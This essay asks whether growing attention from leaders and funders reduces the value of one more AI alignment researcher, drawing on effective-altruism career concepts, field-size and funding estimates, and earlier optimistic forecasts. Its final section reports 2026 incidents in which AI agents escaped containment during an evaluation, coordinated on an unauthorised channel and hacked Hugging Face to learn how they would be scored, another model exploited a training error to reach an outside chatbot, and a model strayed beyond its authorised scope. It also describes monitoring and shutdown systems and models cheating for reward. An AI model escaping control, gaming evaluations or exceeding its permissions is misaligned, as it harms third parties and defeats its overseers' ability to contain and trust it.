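# Does growing elite attention to AI alignment reduce the value of one person's contribution?

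## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes the evaluation of systems, security against misuse, and governance. Alignment is hard partly because developers train a modern AI system on data and feedback rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They then test the result, but tests can expose failures without proving that none remain, as Singh (2026) notes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

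Until recently very few people worked on AI alignment. When the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made its first grants in the area over a decade ago, hardly any other philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. By February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute had over £27 million for alignment research, some of it from OpenAI and Microsoft, and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Elite attention means serious engagement of this sort by leading scientists, company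 heads, officials and large funders, not interest among the public.

Some people conclude that this attention lowers the value of one person's contribution. If hundreds of able people and several governments are already working on the problem, a student choosing a doctorate or an engineer thinking of leaving her job may have less reason to join them. This conclusion contains three claims, and telling them apart takes a few terms from economics and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how a given amount of time or money can do the most good.

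### What one more person adds

The marginal value of work on a problem is the expected good that one more unit of effort does, given all the effort that others will supply. The average value is the expected good that the whole field does, divided by its size. *EA Concept*, an explainer for newcomers to effective altruism, illustrates the difference with economists' example of water and diamonds. Drinking water keeps everyone alive, so its average value is enormous, but in a rich country one more gallon is worth almost nothing. One more diamond is worth a great deal because diamonds are scarce.

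The same gap can exist in a research field. Suppose that a hundred researchers do 1,000 units of good in total, and that one more would bring the total to 1,002. The average is ten units per researcher, but the marginal value of the new researcher is two. Someone who reasons that she would do a lot of good as an alignment researcher because alignment researchers do a lot of good is using the average when she needs the marginal value. This pattern, in which each added unit of effort achieves less than the one before, is called diminishing returns. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* points out that returns can also increase, in which case the marginal value is higher than the average.

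Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a person's work and what would have happened without it. It can be negative even when the work looks heroic. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. The paramedics would have saved the victim's life without causing the injury.

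Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, used to explain it with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it, so her true impact is smaller than 100 lives, though it is hard to say how much smaller. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organisation apologised for having sometimes implied that the true impact in such cases is typically near zero. It can be well above zero because the employer may not hire anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, and the runner-up can do useful work elsewhere.

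A contribution is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. If a committee passes a motion by six votes to five, each of the six votes was pivotal, but if the motion passes by eight to three, none was. A researcher seldom knows in advance whether her work will be pivotal, so the sensible measure is its expected value, which is the probability that it makes the difference multiplied by what the difference is worth. If the stakes are large enough, the expected value can justify a career even when the probability is tiny.

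### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

To compare whole problems, people in effective altruism use a framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, according to the wiki entry *ITN framework*. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantitative definitions:

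- Importance, or scale: how much good would it do to solve the problem?
- Tractability, or solvability: if direct effort on the problem doubled, what fraction of the remaining problem would that solve?
- Neglectedness: how much effort does the problem already receive?

With suitable units the three multiply to the quantity that matters for a decision:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person)

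If 100 people work full time on a problem, and doubling their number would solve a tenth of what remains, then one more person is a 1% increase in effort and solves, very roughly, 0.1% of the remaining problem. If the field has 1,000 people and doubling it would still solve a tenth, one more person is a 0.1% increase and solves about 0.01%, a tenth as much as in the smaller field. 80,000 Hours expects such a decline because people take the best opportunities first. It thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of total effort adds the same benefit.

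This arithmetic is the usual basis for worrying about a crowded field, but the tenfold drop results only from assuming that tractability stayed fixed while the field grew tenfold. In a real field, tractability might rise because newcomers bring tools, computing power or access that existing researchers lacked, or it might fall. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later proposed a variant of the framework that also covers constant and increasing returns. Evidence that one more alignment researcher achieves less therefore has to come from the field itself, not from a low score for neglectedness.

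The definition of the problem matters too. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Alignment is easy to redefine in this way. The field looks crowded if it includes everyone whose work makes commercial AI products follow instructions, but much emptier if it includes only the people who study how a system might conceal its aims from its testers. Neglectedness is also a good sign only where other people have ignored the problem for bad reasons. They may instead have stayed away because nothing useful can be done.

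### Three claims in one

The argument about elite attention combines three claims. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that the more effort the field receives, the less each addition achieves. The second is replacement, meaning that someone else would do the same work. The third is inevitability, meaning that the problem will be solved whatever one person does. A 2013 forum post, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, laid out this last hope for the sake of argument.

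Each of them bears on a different part of a person's counterfactual impact, which is roughly a product:

counterfactual impact ≈ share of the work that nobody else would have done × progress that the work adds × chance that this progress changes the outcome × value of the better outcome

Replacement lowers the share of a person's work that would otherwise have gone undone, diminishing returns lower the progress that the work adds, and inevitability lowers the chance that the progress changes anything. Impact is the product of these three terms, so replacement or inevitability at full strength reduces it to zero, whereas diminishing returns usually only shrink it. Milder versions compound, so if each halves its term, an eighth of the impact is left.

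That compounding is legitimate only if the three rest on separate facts. In *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, Wiblin (2016) noticed that people who score a problem as neglected also mark it up as important, because neglect has left it serious, and as tractable, because nobody has tried the promising approaches. It is easy to make the same mistake in reverse when arguing from elite attention, by treating the number of new researchers as enough evidence for all three effects. A hundred new researchers make the next one's progress smaller only if they have already taken the best projects. They make her replaceable only if one of them would drop something else to do her work in her absence. They make success inevitable only if their work is enough to solve the problem.

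One person's contribution can have diminishing returns even when nobody would replace them and success is not inevitable. In an invented case, Ana, an alignment researcher, has an offer from a large company where a team of eighty tests a well-known alignment method. The team has already run the most informative tests, so Ana would add less than the tenth member did. But the company has searched for a year without finding anyone else with her background, and it will close the post if she declines, so nobody would replace her. Nobody knows whether the method will be ready in time, so success is not inevitable either.

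Ana's other offer is from a small institute where one person studies a failure that almost everyone else ignores. Two people could run experiments that one cannot run alone, so returns are increasing, and here too the outcome is undecided. However, the institute has another candidate, just as good as Ana, who will start on Monday if she says no. The claim about replacement is therefore true of this post, and the rest of the argument is false. If the other candidate withdraws, and engineers elsewhere have already finished a fix that will entirely remove the failure from every system regardless of what the institute finds, then only the claim about inevitability is true. Nobody would do the work in Ana's place, and her arrival would more than double its pace, but the outcome would be the same.

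In both versions of the institute's offer, Ana does more good on the crowded team, so she would have chosen the wrong post if she had only compared team sizes.

Real hiring is less clear-cut than this, and the number of applicants alone doesn't show whether a person is replaceable. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* mentions an organisation that received 670 applications for one post, but several of its interviewees pointed out that posts in the field stay unfilled for months. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and vet the projects. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. When a strong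 candidate turns the job down, the organisation often ends up with one fewer grantmaker, rather than the slightly worse one that the replacement claim would predict.

This is a recruitment notice, and some readers did not believe it. One estimated that the field has only about 28 full-time workers per grantmaker and asked why that was not enough grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the figure probably understates the size of the field, and that it is better to count the people who could work in it if they had funding. Neither side has good numbers. It is still plausible that when money arrives faster than people who can spend it well, attention raises the marginal value of those people.

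### Two replies, and the next best option

People who resist the argument usually make two replies. The first is that attention is uneven, so parts of the problem stay neglected while others get crowded. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving suggests that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders do not receive promising applications. The second reply is that the quality of work differs so much that a good researcher has no real substitute. 80,000 Hours holds that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Both organisations want more people to enter the field, which is a reason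 to check their estimates against other evidence. Neither reply answers the inevitability claim, because if alignment will be solved regardless, even a brilliant researcher achieves little by filling its gaps.

Even if the marginal value of alignment work has fallen, whether someone should leave the field depends on how its current value compares with that of their next best option. Say that a year of alignment research was worth 100 units of good when the field was tiny and is worth 20 now. Someone should then stay if their best alternative is worth 5, but leave if it is worth 30.

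If two problems are equally tractable and one is ten times as important, the framework implies that one more person does the same good in either once the more important problem has ten times as many people. A large problem can therefore attract many people before joining a smaller, less crowded one does more good. 80,000 Hours reasons similarly in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, acknowledging that the risks are more widely discussed than they used to be but still ranking the problem among the most pressing in the world. That ranking is a judgement about importance as much as about crowding. For a reader who thinks the stakes are lower, it would take fewer people working on AI risk to make another problem equally worth joining.

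The next best option also differs from person to person. A machine-learning engineer with no other training may have no option outside AI that is nearly as valuable, while an epidemiologist may have a strong alternative in preventing pandemics. The same fall in the value of alignment work could therefore be enough for the epidemiologist to switch fields but not for the engineer. For many people already in the field, the nearest alternative is another alignment job on a less crowded question. Diminishing returns on their current team would then be a reason to move within alignment, but would give them little reason to leave it.

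## How much attention does alignment receive today?

The argument from elite attention starts from the premise that attention has grown. Two recent measures support this premise. The technical side of the field doubled between 2022 and 2025 by one measure and grew fifteenfold by the other.

### People and papers

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 people working full time, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025, his estimate was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 outside it. He fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures since 2010 and found that they grew 21% a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years. His 2022 model had predicted 484 full-time equivalents in technical research for 2025, and he found 620.

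For the second count, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. He found 68 active technical organisations and 45 others.

Several readers objected to the result. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label. Chinese institutes were also mostly missing, and the researcher's own centre had about 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 in the table. McAleese accepted the main point. The counts of company staff also look low. The table lists 40 technical safety people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and the non-technical table omits Anthropic.

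Other errors make the count too high. McAleese listed Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from transformative AI, and suspected the same of other broad policy institutes. The technical table also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

The fivefold rise in non-technical work is the least reliable part of these estimates. Organisations founded before 2022 account for about 250 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in 2025, yet the 2022 estimate for the whole category was 100. Some of those organisations have no doubt hired since, but part of the rise probably comes from counting organisations that the 2022 estimate left out.

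The second measure counts papers. In 2026 a team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. Based on its title and abstract, the model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. Their number rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, although NeurIPS had not yet taken place that year. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

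Some of this growth could be relabelling. The team acknowledges that the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics is unclear, and the results of a model that reads only titles and abstracts depend on how authors describe their work. Someone who presented a robustness method as engineering in 2019 might well present it as safety research now.

The team also searched the full texts for links to dedicated safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that it could retrieve. Nine papers are too few to give a meaningful percentage, but the number of papers without a link rose from 4 to about 800. The team thinks it missed around a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain the change.

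The two measures overlap from 2022 to 2025:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs at technical AI safety organisations | about 300 | about 600 | 2 times |
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 48 | 744 | 15.5 times |
| Safety's share of accepted papers | 1.0% | 6.1% | 6 times |

Part of the gap arises because the conferences accepted two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Most of the rest arises because the two rows cover different people. A professor whose students write two safety papers a year adds two to the second row and nothing to the first. A company researcher may add to the first row and nothing to the second. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers there, which discouraged people from projects they might not be allowed to publish. Many independent safety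 researchers also skip the conferences and post their results online, because peer review takes months.

Papers also have to be converted to FTEs before the two can be compared. If each of the roughly 800 unlinked papers from 2026 took one person-year of work (a guess), together they took more labour than all the technical organisations McAleese counts supplied. The technical field could easily be double his figure.

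The choice of measure matters a lot to someone deciding whether to join the field. If returns are logarithmic, doubling the field halves the marginal value of a researcher, while a fifteenfold increase cuts it to a fifteenth. The fifteenfold figure applies only if the new papers are about the problem she wants to work on.

More people also want to work on alignment. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer.

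### Whether mainstream research counts

The disagreement about academics predates both measures. Effective altruists used to justify their interest in AI safety partly by the field's small size, citing estimates of fewer than 100 people and about $9 million a year. Gavin Leech objected in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that such figures left out academics in neighbouring areas. Research on making models transparent or robust, for instance, might help control a very advanced system even if the researchers were not thinking of one.

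Leech began with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who, by his estimate, worked on AI. He then modelled the share of their work that was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work spent on capabilities, and S is the share spent on short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. With invented inputs of 90,000 academics, C at 80%, S at 5%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%, the relevant share is 0.9%, or 810 people. Leech discounted academic work by 80% because the academics were not aiming at the problem. That would leave the equivalent of about 160 dedicated researchers, still more than the 100 in the usual estimate.

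He concluded that academia might contribute about as much as the dedicated groups did, though he warned readers not to trust the model's averages. Both terms in the model are multiplied by SL, which represents how much short-term work helps with the long-term problem. Halving SL therefore halves the estimate of academia's contribution, and if short-term work doesn't help at all, the estimate is zero.

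Most of the replies questioned the work's relevance. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people with other goals would seldom help with its core. He credited the dedicated groups with about 70% of the value produced so far, which implies a discount much steeper than 80%. He also noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and named two from the dedicated groups in a single year that seemed more significant. Another commenter guessed that not knowing about the risk might make a researcher's work 10% or 98% less useful.

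Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted Leech's central point but doubted that it changed much. He argued that most neglected problems have large adjacent fields, so counting the spillover lowers AI safety's rank only if AI safety receives more of it than other problems do. Leech replied that the absolute amount of spillover still matters to people planning their work, who need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming. He came to think that his numbers were wrong but that his argument was still sound.

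He had predicted that academia might come to dwarf the dedicated groups, and he was right at least about volume. By 2026, about five in six safety papers at the main conferences had no detectable link to those groups. Shlegeris's objection still stands, because a count of papers doesn't measure SL.

### Money

Philanthropic money has grown even faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. For comparison, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, calculated that a small circle of donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI in all the years up to late 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

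These figures are commitments, and much of the money will take years to spend. The 2026 figure includes $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on rigorous alignment research. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, will receive $68 million over three years. Some of the money will also go on computing power and on higher salaries to compete for staff. Three times the money will therefore buy much less than three times the research, at least at first. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

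Judging by grants, governments give less. Part of the UK's £27 million for alignment research came from companies, and Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited willingness to fund alignment. But governments also employ people directly, and grant totals exclude their salaries. McAleese counted 75 full-time-equivalent staff at the UK institute and 50 at the European AI Office.

Company spending is the hardest to pin down, because the same staff and computers can serve both safety and capabilities. For example, Singh cites a report in The Economist that Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, has raised $8 billion. The company says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Counting all of that money as safety spending gives a sum about five times what Coefficient Giving expects to have committed over three years,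 while counting it all as capabilities spending makes safety look much more neglected. Neither count is right, and there is no obvious way to split the sum.

Even so, safety receives far less money than capabilities. The 29 new AI laboratories on The Economist's list, including Sutskever's, raised $23 billion over two years. That annual rate is about eleven times Coefficient Giving's expected rate of giving for 2026, and it excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fewer than 35% of the 29 had released a commercial product.

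The gap looks much smaller by headcount. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligent AI. 80,000 Hours gives the same rough figure for people working on safety. But Wiblin counts only people with rare expertise, so his figure excludes most of the engineers, chip designers and data-centre staff they depend on. Conference papers suggest a gap somewhere in between, with safety accounting for about one accepted paper in twelve.

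*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates how much spending would be justified, which a comparison with capabilities can't show. It starts from the value that policymakers put on a life, about $10 million in the United States. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified. For the US, that is about $1.5 trillion a year, over a thousand times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The calculation depends on the money reducing the risk, which is in doubt because of the shortage of people.

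Much more funding may be coming. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since gone public, according to Chen (2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). It had already committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, a stake that The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* valued at $75 billion to $100 billion. Counting its founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, about a fifth of its shares are meant for public benefit, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

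None of this is earmarked for alignment. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might pay groups whose jobs AI affects. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in *300 Billion Dollars: Why Are the AI Giants Turning to Philanthropy?* that the OpenAI Foundation has distributed $855 million since March 2026, but that covers all its causes. Still, if a twentieth of Berger's $40 billion went to alignment, that would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The money could also fail to arrive. Chen suspects that the main safety funders have much of their wealth invested in AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies would hit most of them at once.

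### What the leaders did in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the main AI companies began discussing alignment publicly. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, saying that former colleagues there and at OpenAI sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning followed the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, and it spread within days, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. His subsequent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries.

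Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also agreed to "pace the frontier", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September.

Other powerful people rejected the message. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. They were all, in a sense, paying attention to AI risk without adding to the effort to reduce it.

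American lawmakers have become easier to reach. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi quotes a report that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used to struggle to get their attention, went to Washington to meet one representative and about six came. They asked basic questions, such as how much time was left. Rodriguez notes in *It’s still up to us in 2027* that there are now several proposals in Congress to slow frontier AI, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let independent evaluators in. Strong legislation would be harder to pass. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and he thinks an override is unlikely at the current level of concern.

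Nearly all of this engagement is about how fast companies should build AI and who should oversee them. That may matter more to the outcome than any research grant, but a senator who votes for a slowdown leaves just as many research projects for a newcomer to take on. She may add some, since someone has to answer her questions and design the tests that a new law requires. The September headlines are therefore not evidence that alignment research is now crowded.

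Jacob Tsimerman is a better example of elite attention that adds researchers. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and is founding an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten, he wants to hire 10 to 30 by January 2027 and reach 30 to 100 by September 2027. Twelve days after first speaking with him, Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million. A hundred mathematicians would equal about a sixth of the technical FTEs that McAleese counted in 2025.

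### How much of the work reaches the hardest problems

All of these totals give equal weight to very different kinds of work, from keeping chatbots polite to catching systems that hide their aims from testers. The conference study scored how central safety was to each paper, but a paper can be entirely about safety and still deal with an easy part of it. The researchers also wanted to score relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judged this poorly and that human judgements sometimes contradicted each other.

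Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method that made ChatGPT's answers usable and now leads the Alignment Research Center, is pessimistic about the results so far. In the lectures published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think any of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. This doesn't prove that the hard problems lack people, since a large, well-directed field could also have failed to solve them by now.

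The funder Coefficient Giving also sees gaps. The front page of its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders with grants of up to $20 million or more, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". If a tenth of the 999 safety papers from 2026 deal with such problems, a newcomer to them adds to a body of about 100 papers. If only a hundredth do, the total is about ten.

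## Will capable people and institutions solve alignment without extra help?

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out an argument that the world's leaders would manage the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts from the people worried about it. In his post, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, he credited the argument's basic structure to Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, who did not necessarily endorse the details. If the argument is right, the inevitability claim is true and one more alignment researcher changes very little.

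### The argument for hope

The argument has three steps:

- Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI.
- If elites see such signals, they will probably take safety measures.
- If they take safety measures, they will manage the creation of AI just fine.

The post argues that there would be signals because new ideas in AI often need years of small adjustments, and performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly. It argues that leaders would respond to them, citing effective measures against asteroids and the large resources going into climate change, and adds that selfish people have more reason to reduce AI risk than to cut emissions. It also gives reasons the measures might be enough. Leaders could find the best experts by simple markers such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems could help with safety research, and arms races might not be insurmountable.

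Muehlhauser did not endorse this argument and warned that it was not deductively valid. One reason is that the uncertainty in each "probably" adds up. With an 80% chance (an invented figure) at each of the three steps, the chance of getting through all three is about 51%. Another reason is that "safety measures" changes meaning between the second and third steps. Any measure satisfies the second step, but the third is plausible only for measures that are good enough.

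He had an objection to each step. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would come. He also thought that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and that their measures would probably be insufficient. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered his own question with "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected mainstream elites to scramble at the last minute to slow AI down and research ways to control it, probably too late to matter. Paul Christiano was more hopeful. He expected people to practise on slightly easier problems with slightly lower stakes before they met each control problem, and he thought economic incentives would push them to solve it.

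### The optimists of 2019

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, later interviewed researchers who were relatively optimistic that developers would build advanced AI safely. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists five: Ernest Davis, Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Because AI Impacts picked them for their optimism, their views don't show what researchers in general believed.

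In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those who give special weight to the far future. He expected AI to develop gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. He also expected researchers to fix the cause of each failure rather than patch the symptom and redeploy. As an example, he cited the large amount of research that followed when someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was the right decision because the benefits outweighed the harm. He knew that others would disagree with him about whether researchers would fix causes or just patch symptoms, and said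 that historical case studies might change his mind.

Christiano, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, put the loss from failed alignment at about 10% of the expected value of the future, a number he said he had made up. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he described several ways this loss might be avoided. There might be no serious problem, or people might cope with it by trying things, solve it on paper in advance, or refuse to build systems that would destroy what they value. He also expected more people to worry as the evidence improved. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reports his reasoning that the evidence in 2019 did not justify confident pessimism, so a lack of concern then did not show that people would stay unconcerned.

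None of this made him think that extra researchers were useless. He guessed that good preparation could cut the loss from 10% to 5%, and that one more person could easily supply a thousandth of that improvement:

5% × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000 of the expected value of the future

He called this a good deal. The thousandth depended on how few people were working on the problem, so it would be smaller today. But the calculation shows that someone can expect things to go well and still put a high value on one more person's contribution.

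Adam Gleave worked on safety partly because several technical problems might appear with little warning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave* (2019), he said he thought a few extra people could have unusually high leverage, especially if they got other AI researchers to pay attention. A newcomer in 2026 presumably has less of that leverage, because the field already gets more attention than it did in 2019.

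Christiano has since become more worried. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gives his later estimates: a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The second figure includes takeover, other routes to extinction, and other kinds of lasting damage. Neither figure measures the same thing as his 2019 estimate of 10%, which covered only alignment failures. But his 2026 lectures, in which he found none of the proposed fixes reliable yet, are much gloomier than the interview.

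Shah has changed his mind less. He now leads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, and in December 2025 he told Wiblin that he still knew of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. But he also described how hard it is to get fixes into products. Google's Gemini models have to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speaking many languages to running fast, and a change that improves safety can make it harder to meet any of the others. A company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah thinks the companies do care, but he advises outsiders to treat them as "apathetic" and to bring them fixes that are easy to adopt. In 2019 he expected researchers to correct problems as they came up, but by 2025 his team was having trouble making fixes even though it mostly knew what to do.

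### What happened after the warnings

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a clear warning. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find information about how the evaluation would score them.

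This is close to what Shah and Christiano had predicted, a serious failure that everyone could still learn from. It doesn't show that every dangerous tendency will produce visible warning signs. Shah told Wiblin that he thought a sudden jump in capability was unlikely, but that a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot between versions. Some problems are also hard for leaders to see.

OpenAI did respond to the attack by pausing some frontier training and moving resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited the attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September. By 11 September so many people were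 using it that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. That week Sam Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult.

Later in September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* (2026). The company has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research model within 35 seconds. A second AI model monitors each frontier model in training and can order it to stop. One of these monitors caught the September incident,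 which is a real improvement on July, little more than two months earlier, when the victim raised the alarm.

Control Room makes a misbehaving model easier to stop, but it doesn't make the model less likely to misbehave. Shah's optimism rested on researchers correcting the causes of failures, whereas Control Room contains the effects. OpenAI also promised more alignment research, which could address the causes, but that research will take longer to judge.

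The clearest commercial sacrifice involved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether seven weeks were enough to correct the fault or only to work around it.

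Anthropic acted without a specific incident prompting it. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), listed the transfers among several costly steps Anthropic took beyond the delay.

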